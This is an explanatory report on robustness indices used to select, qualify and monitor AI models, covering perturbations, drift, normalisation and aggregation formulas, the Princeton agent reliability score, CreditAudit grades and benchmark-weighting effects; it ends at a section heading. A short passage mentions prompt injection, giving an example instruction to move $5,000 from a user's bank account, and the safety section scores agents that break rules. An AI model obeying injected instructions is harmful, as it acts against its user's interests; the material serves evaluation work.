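# Robustness indices as deployment criteria for AI models: single-number scores and monitoring for drift

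## What is a robustness index, and which decisions could it inform?

A robustness index is a single number that summarises how well an AI model's performance holds up under a stated set of changed conditions. The model may be a classifier that reads X-rays, a language model that answers customers' questions, or an agent, which is a language model that carries out tasks by calling other software. Developers mostly test these systems on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with known answers. Benchmark tasks tend to be "clean", meaning they leave out problems that occur in real use, such as typing errors, differences between hospitals' scanners, database timeouts and deliberate attempts to trick the system. To build an index, testers measure performance on the clean tasks, change the conditions, measure again, and combine the results into one number. An organisation could use that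 number to choose between models, to decide whether one is fit for release, or to check later that it is still fit.

Accuracy on clean tasks is a poor substitute for a measurement of robustness. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared 41 models at recognising what a user wants, such as that "wake me at six" is a request for an alarm. The most accurate model on clean text, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, lost 11.7 percentage points when the testers added random typos. A close relative, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, lost 1.3. The test used only 500 samples and a single random draw of typos, so the exact gap is unreliable, but it is large. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that typos and spacing changes lowered accuracy by several points even in the largest models it tested.

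### Robustness of what, and to what?

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness*, a paper on technical standards for the EU's AI Act, that calling a model robust is too vague without further detail. The intuitive definition, that small changes in input should cause only small changes in output, does not specify which changes and outputs matter or how small the changes must be. They therefore separate the "robustness of what" (the aspect of performance that must stay stable) from the "robustness to what" (the changes it must withstand). A robustness claim also needs to state the operating conditions, meaning the range of inputs, users and surroundings in which the model is meant to work, and the loss of performance that its users can tolerate.

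Tamponi and colleagues use a filter that picks out harmless videos for children to show that the right measure depends on the job. Nearly everything this filter lets through must be harmless, even if it blocks some good cartoons, so the "of what" is the share of allowed videos that are harmless. The "to what" might be grainy phone footage and misspelt titles. The operating conditions might be an app for under-sevens in two countries, and the tolerated loss might be one extra harmful video in ten thousand. All four answers may change if the same filter is used in a school library for teenagers. Nobody can check the claim that the filter is robust unless all four are specified.

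The same paper compares two medical studies of neural networks that detect disease in images. Both studies measure how well the network separates diseased from healthy cases before and after a change. In the kidney cancer study, the change was six deliberate attacks on images of tissue. In the tuberculosis study, the researchers trained the network on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American X-rays as well. Both studies report their results in the same unit, but the first measures how well the network withstands attacks, and the second measures how well it works on X-rays from another country.

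There is also a logical reason to state limits. In *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, Hornischer (2026) considers a classifier of handwritten digits and a requirement that seems natural. Whenever the model labels an image "2", it must give the same label to every realistic image within some small fixed distance. Suppose that a series of realistic images gradually turns an image labelled "2" into one that the model labels differently, and that each step is smaller than the fixed distance. Because the first image is labelled "2", the next must be too, and so on to the last, which contradicts its different label. The model can therefore meet the requirement only if it gives the label to every image or to none. Hornischer finds this fixed-range notion too strong, and a notion whose range may vary freely from input to input too weak; a probabilistic version looks more promising to him. A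 robustness index avoids the problem in a similar way, because it measures how often performance holds up over a sample of cases. For the same reason, even a high index guarantees nothing about any single case.

### Kinds of change

A model may have to withstand four broad kinds of change. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it receives in use. The shift is natural when it arises on its own, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or serves a different population.

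A perturbation is a change that testers deliberately make to an input, an instruction or a tool, such as harmless rewording or noise, that leaves the right answer the same. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of rewording "cancel my subscription" as "end my plan".

Faults in surrounding systems include timeouts and garbled replies from other software. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish these from format changes, such as a database returning its columns in a new order.

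A model that withstands thousands of random typos can still fail on a single input designed by an attacker, who looks for the change that does the most damage. For example, a small sticker can make a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Agents face a newer threat, prompt injection, in which an attacker slips the agent an instruction that its user never authorised. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an instruction to transfer $5,000 out of the user's bank account.

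A model that is robust to one kind of change may not be robust to another, and image classifiers provided early evidence of this. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), researchers trained copies of one network on photographs with particular artificial defects. With some exceptions, each copy became robust only to the defects it was trained on. Networks trained to resist attacks got worse at handling some ordinary defects, such as low contrast. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) notes that a model that withstands changes of colour may still fail when the background changes.

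Disturbances can also affect agents at different points in their work. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested four of these points: the tool descriptions, the user's request, the results that a tool returns, and the software as it runs. Across seven models, disturbed tool results were the main source of failure. When two kinds of disturbance were combined, performance on each kind alone did not explain the outcome. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that most scored near the maximum when software faults were injected or data formats were altered, but that scores varied widely between models when the instructions were reworded. The researchers add that their faults and format changes cover only part of what agents meet in practice, so the high scores may overstate the models' robustness.

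*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reports that different types of harmless change had much the same effect, as if each simply added noise, and that no type was systematically harder than the rest. If that holds generally, a few such tests could replace many. But in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, typos did far more damage than lower-case text, missing punctuation or swapped words. This may be because replacing a space with a tab, one of the changes in the first study, leaves every word legible, while a typo does not. It is therefore unclear whether robustness to one harmless change carries over to others, and neither result supports assuming that it carries over to faults or attacks.

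### Selection, qualification and monitoring

Different uses of an index require different kinds of accuracy. An index used to select between models only has to rank them correctly, so every score can be too high as long as the order is right.

A well-known test showed that image classifiers can keep their ranking on new data even when their accuracy falls. Recht and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new test images for ImageNet, a widely used benchmark, by following the method used to collect the originals. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) reports that models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images but that their ranking remained intact. On one version of the new set, where an answer counted as correct if the right label was among five guesses, the top thirteen models lost at most one point of accuracy and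 none moved by more than one place. A buyer could therefore have used the old scores to choose the best classifier, but a supplier could not have relied on them to promise a client a certain level of accuracy.

That evidence concerns accuracy, and rankings by robustness may carry over less well from one benchmark to another. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) ranked ten models by how much of their score they lost under perturbation, and the rankings on two agent benchmarks were almost independent. An index can only rank models correctly for conditions similar to those it was measured under.

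Qualification is the decision that a model is fit for a stated use under stated operating conditions. The score must be meaningful on its own, because the organisation compares it with a pass mark rather than with another model's score. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a company could require minimum levels of consistency and safety before it moves an agent from a closed pilot into production, much as aircraft systems need certification before they enter service. Whether a given level is good enough depends on who checks the work. In their example, an agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful as an assistant, because a person reviews its output, but unacceptable when it acts alone.

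Monitoring checks whether a model in use is still as good as it was. The index is comparable over time only if every round uses the same test items, perturbations and scoring. According to *perturber* (2026), which presents a shared software library for altering text, research teams keep writing their own routines for typos and rewording, and small differences between the routines mean that the resulting robustness figures are not directly comparable. A company would have the same problem if its engineers rewrote their typo generator between rounds. A small dip in an index may also be due to chance alone. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, with the models' adjustable randomness at zero where the settings allowed it, and the agents still often solved a task in one run and failed it in another.

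A number can meet one of these needs but not the others. A rank such as "third of ten" orders the models, but it doesn't show whether any of them is fit for the job. A model's rank can also change when the model hasn't, for example from third to fifth when two better models come out.

Xu and colleagues disturbed four parts of the input (the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier steps, and the description of the tools) by leaving information out, adding irrelevant material or putting in errors. They applied the twelve resulting combinations to 25 tasks from each benchmark. On a benchmark of professional work in banking, consulting and law, Kimi-K3 scored 40.0 on clean tasks and 39.0 on disturbed ones, a relative loss of 2.5%, which was the smallest of the ten models. GPT-5.6-Sol lost 5.7%, falling from 85.5 to 80.6, but still scored much higher than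 Kimi-K3.

Relative loss ranks Kimi-K3 ahead on steadiness, though the difference may be too small to be meaningful on 25 tasks. A firm that selected on relative loss alone would choose a model that scores less than half as much as GPT-5.6-Sol under the same disturbances. Relative loss is also a poor basis for qualification, because a model can lose only 2.5% and still do the job badly every time. It isn't enough for monitoring by itself either. If an update raised Kimi-K3 to 60 on clean tasks and 51 on disturbed ones, its relative loss would rise to 15%, which looks like decay even though the model would do better under both conditions.

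### The case for a single number

An index can still be useful despite these difficulties. Without a common figure, each supplier can choose the test that suits its own product, and buyers cannot compare claims. Tamponi and colleagues credit benchmarks with providing shared, reproducible conditions for comparing models, but insist that their relevance depends on the task and the type of robustness. With a shared index, a buyer can also write a figure into a contract and an auditor can rerun the test to check it, neither of which is possible when a sales brochure just calls a model "robust".

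Tracking robustness can also take little effort once the initial setup is done. In *Industrial AI Robustness Card*, Windmann, Lyashenko and colleagues (2025) devised a standard record, or card, for models that work on streams of industrial measurements. They tried it on a model that forecasts the penicillin concentration in a simulated fermentation. Most of the effort went into organising the data and test scenarios at the start, after which software could produce the card more or less automatically. A single chart let an engineer compare the current model with its past versions at a glance. The chart shows each scenario separately, although the protocol also allows one combined score.

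The best argument for a single index may be that release is a yes-or-no decision, so someone has to weigh robustness to typos, timeouts and attacks against each other. A committee that looks through forty charts and then votes does this with weights nobody can inspect, while an index puts the weights in writing, where others can object to them.

Rabanser and colleagues, who favour scores, compute an overall reliability score in which robustness is one of three equally weighted parts. They leave safety out of it because an average can hide the worst-scoring cases. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have a high average score. They treat safety as a separate hard constraint, and advise users to look at the individual measures that matter most for their application.

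### Drift

Monitoring is necessary because of drift, a change over time in the data, in the relation between data and right answers, or in the model itself. All three can affect an agent that handles refunds for an online shop. If customers start to dictate their messages instead of typing them, the inputs change, which is called data drift. If the shop cuts its return period from thirty days to fourteen, the same message can now call for a refusal instead of a refund, which is called concept drift. The model itself changes when its provider releases a new version under the same name.

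A robustness index does not detect all of these equally well. A fixed re-test set, which is a set of test items that the shop runs repeatedly, is suited to revealing a change in the model because the questions and answer key stay the same. For the same reason, it cannot detect data drift or concept drift. Data drift shows up only in live inputs, and Windmann and colleagues recommend describing the expected operating range in advance so that operators notice early when data leave it. Detecting concept drift also requires an updated answer key. With an old one, the shop could record the same index every month while its agent kept paying refunds that the new policy forbids.

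## How is a robustness index calculated?

To calculate a robustness index, testers choose tasks, choose perturbations and their severity, score the model, normalise the scores to make them comparable, and combine them into one number. Each step involves judgement, so two competent teams can test the same model and publish very different indices. Readers cannot tell from the index alone which choices a team made.

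### Choosing tasks and perturbations

The tasks determine what the index measures, so the testers have to judge which tasks resemble the intended use and whether the answer key is correct. In their study of agents, Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks. They took 165 questions from GAIA, which require an agent to search the web, read files and reason in several steps. The other benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. The team kept 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys.

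Errors of this kind distort some measures more than others. Suppose an agent solves 20 of the 50 tasks without perturbation and 16 with it, and that nobody could pass the 24 faulty tasks. Its accuracy falls from 40% to 32%, a drop of 8 percentage points. On the 26 sound tasks alone, its accuracy falls from 77% to 62%, a drop of 15 points. In both cases the agent keeps 80% of its unperturbed score. This may be why Rabanser and colleagues, who measure robustness with ratios, found much higher accuracy on the cleaned set but no consistent change in robustness.

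Testers have to judge whether a perturbation leaves the right answer the same and the task equally hard. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o, reword each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and missing capitals. One of their sample questions asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and one of its rewordings names both France and Paris. The right answer is the same, but the task is easier because the agent no longer has to work out which city the question is about.

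Severity matters because an index cannot separate models if the changes are so mild that every model copes or so harsh that every model fails. A test can also be milder than it sounds. In the same study, the test software injected a fault into 20% of the agent's calls to other software. Each fault had three chances to clear, with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. The paper describes these as retries by the agent, but in its pseudocode the test software makes them automatically. By that pseudocode, a fault has a 10.5% chance of surviving all three (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so only about 2% of calls end in an error that the agent has to deal with. This may partly explain the near-maximum scores mentioned earlier.

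The format changes came in three strengths, and the researchers used the middle one. It renamed data fields, rewrote "14:00:00" as "2:00 PM" and wrapped replies in an extra layer of structure. The severe setting, which would also have replaced "basic economy" with the code "Y" and added irrelevant text, might have separated the models more clearly.

### Scoring and normalising

Testers usually score each task 1 for success and 0 for failure, and accuracy is the average score. They also have to decide what counts as success. In its airline tasks, for example, τ-bench compares the database after the conversation with the correct final state. An agent that changes the right booking without checking the customer's identity passes, because the check wouldn't have changed the database.

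Normalising turns raw accuracy into a measure of how much performance survived the change. The two simplest formulas are:

retention ratio = perturbed accuracy ÷ clean accuracy

absolute drop = clean accuracy − perturbed accuracy

Suppose that model A scores 90% on clean tasks and 72% on perturbed ones, while model B scores 70% and 63%.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
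| Clean accuracy | 90% | 70% | A |
| Perturbed accuracy | 72% | 63% | A |
| Absolute drop | 18 points | 7 points | B |
| Retention ratio | 0.80 | 0.90 | B |

As with Kimi-K3 and GPT-5.6-Sol, the steadier model does worse under perturbation, with B getting nine fewer tasks right in every hundred than A. B's steadiness is still valuable to an organisation that plans around the clean score. A company that hired enough staff to handle A's 10 clean failures in every hundred requests would face 28 under perturbation, whereas with B it would have planned for 30 and would face 37.

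The retention ratio and the absolute drop can also rank models differently. A model that falls from 90% to 80% accuracy loses 10 points and keeps 89% of its score, while one that falls from 40% to 32% loses only 8 points but keeps 80%. The absolute drop favours the weaker model here because it started with fewer points to lose.

The retention ratio is less reliable for weak models. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses at random scores about 25% with or without perturbation, so its retention ratio is about 1. Testers can correct for this by subtracting 25 points from both accuracies before dividing. If A's and B's scores had come from such a test, this correction would lower their ratios to 0.72 and 0.84. The ratio is also noisier when the clean score is low. On a set of 26 tasks, one extra failure under perturbation lowers the ratio by 0.05 for a model that solves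 20 clean tasks, but by 0.10 for a model that solves 10.

### Dividing by a reference model

Some perturbations are harder than others for every model. An early index for image classifiers, the mean corruption error, deals with this by comparing each model with a fixed reference model. It belongs to ImageNet-C, a benchmark that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. They applied 15 artificial defects, including fog, blur and several kinds of noise, to photographs from ImageNet, each at five levels of severity. Their reference model was AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. The index works with error rates, so lower is better:

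corruption error for one defect = the model's error rates added up over the five severities ÷ AlexNet's error rates added up over the same five

mean corruption error = the average of the 15 corruption errors

Both are usually expressed as percentages. A model that makes half as many errors as AlexNet on fog has a corruption error of 50% for fog, and halving AlexNet's errors on a much harder defect also gives 50%. Without the division by AlexNet's errors, the hardest defects could dominate the average.

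The choice of reference model is a judgement, and it can decide which model scores better, because errors on a corruption count for less when the reference model has a high error rate on it. Suppose one model has error rates of 20% on fog and 60% on noise, while another has 40% on both. If the reference model's error rates are 40% on fog and 80% on noise, the corruption errors average 62.5% for the first model and 75% for the second. If the reference model's rates are 80% on fog and 40% on noise, the averages are 87.5% and 75%, and the order reverses.

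The mean corruption error also rewards plain accuracy, because a model that makes fewer errors on clean photographs usually makes fewer on damaged ones too. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore defined a relative version, which subtracts each model's clean error rate from its other error rates before the division, to compare how much worse the defects make each model. By this measure, they found almost no progress from AlexNet to the later and far more accurate ResNet networks. The two measures disagree in the same way as those for models A and B, but with a reference model added. Neither measure establishes whether scores on artificial defects predict performance on natural shifts.

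### Aggregating the results

Most indices cover several perturbations, so the testers need a rule for combining the scores into one number. Suppose model C scores 90%, 90% and 30% under three perturbations, and model D scores 68%, 66% and 64%.

| Rule | Calculation for n scores | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Add the scores and divide by n | 70 | 66 |
| Geometric mean | Multiply the scores and take the nth root | 62.4 | 66.0 |
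| Worst-case score | Take the lowest score | 30 | 64 |
| Spread (standard deviation) | Square each score's distance from the mean, add the squares, divide by n − 1 and take the square root | 34.6 | 2.0 |

C wins on the arithmetic mean but loses on every other measure. The arithmetic mean lets a high score offset a low one, point for point. That is reasonable if the three conditions are equally common and every failure is equally serious, because the mean is then the share of cases the model gets right. If some conditions are more common than others, the testers can use a weighted mean. C stays ahead of D until the third condition has about 40% of the total weight, if the other two conditions split the rest evenly. Changing the weights between tasks can also change which model wins.

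The geometric mean responds to proportional losses. If one of C's scores halves, the geometric mean falls by about 21%, whether the score went from 90 to 45 or from 30 to 15. The arithmetic mean would fall by 15 points in the first case and 5 in the second. The geometric mean therefore penalizes a model more for doing very badly in one condition, and a single score of zero makes the whole index zero.

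The worst-case score suits uses where an attacker can choose the condition, or where the model must not fail badly under any condition. However, it depends on a single measurement, so one unlucky run can determine the whole index. Adding conditions can lower the score but never raise it, so a worst case over three perturbations is not comparable with one over thirty.

The spread measures steadiness and ignores how good the model is. A model that scores 10% under every perturbation has a spread of zero.

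*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents AURORA, a tool that attacks classifiers trained on tables of data and gives each a score out of 100. The score is 100 minus the average of three percentages: how often an attack forces the answer the attacker wants, how often it changes the answer at all, and what share of its clean accuracy the model loses. The average-case version averages each percentage over all the attack methods, while the worst-case version uses the most effective method for each. A test of a network security model shows that the two versions can be far apart.

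Silva and colleagues tried AURORA on a model that detects intrusions in network traffic. Its average-case score was 65, which the tool labels "robust", and its worst-case score was 13, labelled "not robust". One attack method cut the model's accuracy from 99.3% to 11.3%, while another changed none of its answers. The average-case score counts that failed method in the model's favour. Without it, the published results would give an average-case score of about 54, or "moderately robust". Anyone could therefore raise the average-case score by adding more attacks that don't work.

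AURORA also discounts attacks that produce impossible data, such as a network connection with several protocols at once. It does so reasonably, but it still includes these attacks in the calculation, counting them as having almost failed. When the researchers used attack methods designed for other kinds of data, which mostly produced impossible data, the same model scored 83 on average and 73 in the worst case. Silva and colleagues warn that a user could mistake this result for real robustness when the test was poorly chosen. A worst-case score reflects only the strongest attack that the testers tried.

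### The Princeton agent reliability score

Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton University, built their agent reliability score from several of these parts. They calculate three robustness ratios, one each for injected faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions:

robustness ratio = the smaller of 1 and (accuracy under the disturbance ÷ clean accuracy)

This is the retention ratio with a cap. The cap keeps every score between 0 and 1, but it removes chance increases above 1 while leaving chance decreases in place. Suppose rewording has no effect on an agent, and chance alone moves its measured ratio to 1.05 in half of all tests and to 0.95 in the other half. The average ratio is correctly 1. With the cap, every 1.05 becomes 1, and the average falls to 0.975. The cap also hides any gain from a perturbation that makes tasks easier, as the rewording about Paris does.

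The robustness score is the arithmetic mean of the three ratios. It then goes into a wider average:

overall reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) ÷ 3

Consistency is itself an average of three parts: whether repeated runs of a task end the same way, whether the agent takes similar steps each time, and whether the runs use similar amounts of time and money. For the first part, the researchers calculate (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs in which the agent solves it, and average the results over all tasks. An agent that solves each task in three of five runs scores 0.04, while an agent with the same accuracy that always solves the same 60% of the tasks and always fails the rest scores 1.

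The researchers prefer the second agent because its owner can learn which tasks not to give it. But an agent that fails every task in every run also scores 1 on this measure. Rabanser and colleagues observed a milder form of this in some models, which were more consistent on the hardest questions, probably because they reliably failed them.

After each task, the agent rates its confidence in its own work. Its predictability score is 1 minus the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between that confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that is 90% confident loses 0.01 on a task it solved and 0.81 on a task it failed.

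Because of the two rounds of averaging, each robustness ratio counts for only one ninth of the overall score. If an agent's ratio for reworded instructions fell from 1.0 to 0.7, its overall reliability would fall by just 0.033. The drop in that ratio would be serious for a company whose customers write in their own words, but it would barely show in the overall score.

In the study, overall reliability rose only slightly across models released over about two years. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Robustness on GAIA was one of the few measures that improved noticeably, which isn't visible in the overall score. Larger models also tended to be more robust but were often less consistent, so these differences partly offset each other in the average.

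The effect of rewording also depended on the benchmark. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline booking system in τ-bench limits the effect because it allows only a few sequences of actions. An agent that misreads a question on GAIA can start an entirely different web search and make further mistakes as a result.

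Safety gets a separate score so that the average doesn't hide rare disasters. For example, an agent that scores 0.7 on consistency, 0.7 on predictability and 0.9 on robustness has an overall reliability of 0.77, the average of the three. If it also causes a catastrophe in 1% of its tasks, its safety score is 0.99, and including that score with equal weight would raise its overall reliability to 0.82.

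The safety score has the same weakness in itself, as its formula shows:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

A violation means the agent broke a rule, for example by refunding the wrong amount. Severity is 0.25 for a low-level violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of its tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of them, though few companies would regard the two as equally safe. Rabanser and colleagues also publish the frequency and severity separately, and those figures distinguish the two agents. Taking safety out of the overall average solves only part of the problem, and a company that treats safety as a hard limit should set that limit on the separate figures.

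### CreditAudit: grading models by their spread

Song, An and colleagues (2026), in *CreditAudit*, use the spread instead of a ratio. They were interested in system prompts, which are the standing instructions that a company gives a language model before any user writes to it. Companies revise these instructions often, and a harmless revision can change how well the model works. The researchers wrote ten ordinary system prompts, such as one that asks for concise answers and one that asks for careful checking. They tested 13 models under each prompt on three multiple-choice benchmarks: GPQA, which covers difficult science questions, TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and MMLU-Pro, which covers general knowledge. The index has three formulas:

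score under one prompt = the average of the three benchmark scores under that prompt

mean ability = the average of the ten prompt scores

spread = the standard deviation of the ten prompt scores

The spread is not divided by a clean score, because none of the ten prompts counts as the clean one. The spread then determines a grade in the style of a credit rating. The quarter of the models with the smallest spreads gets AAA, the next quarter AA, the next A, and the last BBB. In this test, the cutoffs between grades were 1.30, 1.57 and 2.04 points. Seed-1.6-Flash had the smallest spread (0.63) and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite the largest (2.63).

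The grade doesn't measure how good a model is, so Song and colleagues report the mean ability next to it. For agents and high-stakes uses, they recommend choosing a low spread first and then the best score among the steady models, though they add that the rule isn't universal. Following the rule can lead to a poor choice. Across the ten prompts, Qwen3-32B, graded AAA, averaged between 57.0 and 61.0 on the three benchmarks, while Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, graded BBB, averaged between 63.3 and 70.3. A buyer who cared about all three benchmarks equally would have done better with the BBB model under every prompt.

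Some of the measured spread may come from something other than the models' sensitivity to prompts. The models answered each question only once under each prompt, so the spread includes run-to-run variation. A prompt that is harder for all the models also adds to it. Song and colleagues checked for differences in prompt difficulty and describe the average score over all models as nearly uniform across prompts, but their published scores give an average of 62.7 under one prompt and 60.3 under another. A gap of about 2.5 points is small compared with the differences in ability between the models, but large compared with limits of 1.30, 1.57 and 2.04.

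### When opposite swings cancel out

A more serious problem is that Song and colleagues average the benchmark scores before taking the spread, so a gain on one benchmark can hide a loss on another. Suppose a model scores 80% on science and 60% on general knowledge under one prompt, and a second prompt reverses the two scores. The average is 70% both times, so the spread is zero, even though each score moved by 20 points.

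The general formula uses the variance, which is the square of the spread. For three benchmarks:

overall variance = (sum of the three benchmark variances + 2 × sum of the three covariances) ÷ 9

The covariance of two benchmarks is positive if their scores tend to rise and fall together, and negative if one tends to rise when the other falls. Negative covariances reduce the overall variance, so a model can look steady because its scores swing in opposite directions.

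Seed-1.6-Flash, the model with the best grade, scored 63 on GPQA, 75 on TruthfulQA and 74 on MMLU-Pro under one prompt, and 67, 67 and 78 under another. Its average was 70.67 both times because the eight-point loss on TruthfulQA cancelled out the four-point gains on the other two. If the three benchmarks had varied independently, their separate spreads would have produced an overall spread of about 1.2, but the actual figure was 0.63.

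Averaging across the three benchmarks hid a large drop in Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's scores on MMLU-Pro. The model usually scored above 70 there, but it scored 51 under one prompt and 45 under another, for a spread of 11.07. Under both prompts it scored above its average on each of the other two benchmarks, which partly offset the drop, and its overall spread was only 2.63. The model still got the lowest grade. But a company that wanted it for general-knowledge questions would learn little from the overall spread about the risk of losing more than 20 points after a routine change of instructions.

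Calculating the spread on each benchmark first and then averaging the three spreads would prevent this cancellation and change some of the grades. GLM-4.5 has an overall spread of 1.51 and a grade of AA, while its smaller relative GLM-4.5-Air has a spread of 2.25 and a grade of BBB. Their separate benchmark spreads average 3.69 for GLM-4.5 and 2.73 for GLM-4.5-Air, so the two models would swap grades if the same quarters applied to these averages. GLM-4.5-Air tends to do better or worse on all three benchmarks at once, while GLM-4.5's scores move more on each benchmark but in directions that offset each other.

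The right order depends on how the model will be used. If a company's work is an equal mixture of the three kinds of question, gains on one kind make up for losses on another, and the published order is appropriate. If the company will use the model for only one kind, the other two benchmarks should not affect its decision. Song and colleagues acknowledge that averaging can obscure where instability comes from, and they also publish the spread on each benchmark, but the grade uses only the overall figure.

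### Grades that depend on the other models

The boundaries between grades are quartiles, which divide the tested models into four groups of roughly equal size. A model's grade therefore depends on which other models were tested. About a quarter of them will get the best grade, AAA, and about a quarter the worst, BBB, however steady or erratic they all are.

If Song and colleagues had left out the three models graded BBB, the limits for the remaining ten would fall to about 1.26, 1.47 and 1.74, based on the published figures and the usual method of calculating quartiles. Six of the ten would lose a grade without any change in their scores. Qwen3-32B would drop from AAA to AA, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2 from AA to A, and two DeepSeek models and Llama-3.3-70B from A to BBB. Conversely, a supplier could improve its own product's grade by persuading the testers to add a few competitors that are more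 erratic.

This does little harm when choosing among the models in the test, because the order of their spreads stays the same. It is a problem for anyone who writes "at least AA" into a contract or compares this year's grade with last year's. Fixing the limits at 1.30, 1.57 and 2.04 would make a grade independent of the other models, but someone would then have to justify those numbers by the harm a given spread causes in use.

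## How far does the ranking depend on the choice of benchmarks and the mix of tasks?

Suppose a company needs one model for a mixture of chat and coding work. Under perturbation, model A scores 90 on a chat test and 50 on a coding test, while model B scores 75 and 70. If both tests count equally, B leads by 72.5 to 70. But A is 15 points better at chat and B is 20 points better at code, so the order depends on how much of the work is chat:

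break-even share of chat = B's lead on code ÷ (B's lead on code + A's lead on chat) = 20 ÷ 35 ≈ 57%

A leads above that share and B leads below it. The testers can also reverse the order without openly changing any weights. If they add a second chat test that nearly duplicates the first and average all three results, chat makes up two thirds of the index and A leads by 76.7 to 73.3, even though the extra test adds almost no new information about either model.

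The company can take the weights from its own traffic instead of accepting the testers' mix. If 70% of last month's requests were chat and 30% were code, A is the better choice, provided all failures are equally harmful. If a failure in code is twice as harmful as one in chat, the weights become 0.7 for chat and 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 for code. Chat's share of the total weight then falls to 54%, and B leads again. The mix may also change after the company has chosen, so the company needs to monitor it.

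Many companies know their mix only roughly. If a company estimates that chat makes up 60% to 80% of its use, A is the better choice, but an estimate of 50% to 65% includes the break-even point, so either model could be better. If testers publish the break-even share next to the index, buyers can see whether they need a better estimate. If one model were better at both chat and code, it would rank first under any mix.

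### How often the winner changes

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, argued that a method can look superior because researchers happened to adopt benchmarks that suit it. They took the scores of more than 55 models on SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tasks, and recalculated the average for different selections of tasks. The 70 possible selections of four tasks produced six different winners. Almost 60 of the 70 rankings of the top three disagreed with each other. Many of the models were variants of one design, differing in details such as how the network normalises its internal values, so they are probably easier to reorder than the models on a typical buyer's list.

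A much larger test used the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, on which the company Hugging Face ranked freely available language models by their average score on six benchmarks. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, analysed the results of 4,576 models. Two of the benchmarks, BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) and MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. Sha and Zhao measure such overlap with "effective dimensionality", a rough upper estimate of how many independent tests a suite amounts to. The calculation splits the variation in scores into uncorrelated components and compares their sizes:

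effective dimensionality = (sum of the components' variances)² ÷ sum of the squared variances

The result is 1 if one component accounts for all the variance, and k if k components share it equally. For two tests with equally spread scores and a correlation of r, the formula reduces to 2 ÷ (1 + r²). Two uncorrelated tests count as 2, while two with a correlation of 0.96 count as 1.04. The six benchmarks on the leaderboard together count as about 1.7.

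BBH and MMLU-Pro thus count much the same ability twice, like the two chat tests in the example. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro, the leader fell to fourth place and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. Still, the published rank correlation implies that about 97% of all pairs of models kept their order, and nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten. A buyer could therefore largely ignore the change when drawing up a shortlist of ten good models, but not when choosing the single best one.

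Sha and Zhao also kept all six benchmarks and drew 10,000 sets of random weights for them. They repeated this while varying how unequal the weights could be.

| How the random weights were spread | Draws in which the leader changed |
|---|---|
| Close to equal | 12% |
| Moderately uneven | 19% |
| Every possible mix equally likely | 38% |
| Mostly concentrated on a few benchmarks | 63% |

When every mix of tasks was equally likely, 23 different models ranked first at least once. The model that led when all benchmarks had equal weight ranked 441st on the mathematics benchmark. The choice of benchmarks can matter even more than their weights. The best set of four benchmarks kept about 97% of pairs of models in their original order, while the worst kept about 88%.

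The order at the top of the table is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks, partly because scores on different benchmarks agree less for the strongest models. Sha and Zhao calculated the effective dimensionality for groups of 500 models with similar overall scores. It was about 1.4 for good but not outstanding models, and 2.5 for the strongest group. They suggest that leading developers emphasise different things in training, such as reasoning or following instructions, which gives their models more varied strengths.

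Benchmarks may disagree more on a buyer's shortlist than on a whole leaderboard for another reason. Across all 4,576 models, scores on the mathematics benchmark and on MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories, correlated at about +0.5, mainly because larger models tend to do better at both. In a selected group of 188 mostly well-known models, the correlation was −0.64. Sha and Zhao warn that this result is specific to that group. Still, comparing only models of similar size and price removes much of the variation that made the benchmarks agree.

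They also prove that if two standardised scores have a correlation of r, no positively weighted sum can have a correlation above √((1 + r) ÷ 2) with both of them. An equally weighted average reaches this limit. At r = 0.96 the limit is 0.99, so the average represents both tests well. At r = −0.64 the limit is 0.42, so a high average is weak evidence of a model's position on either test.

### More tasks do not always help

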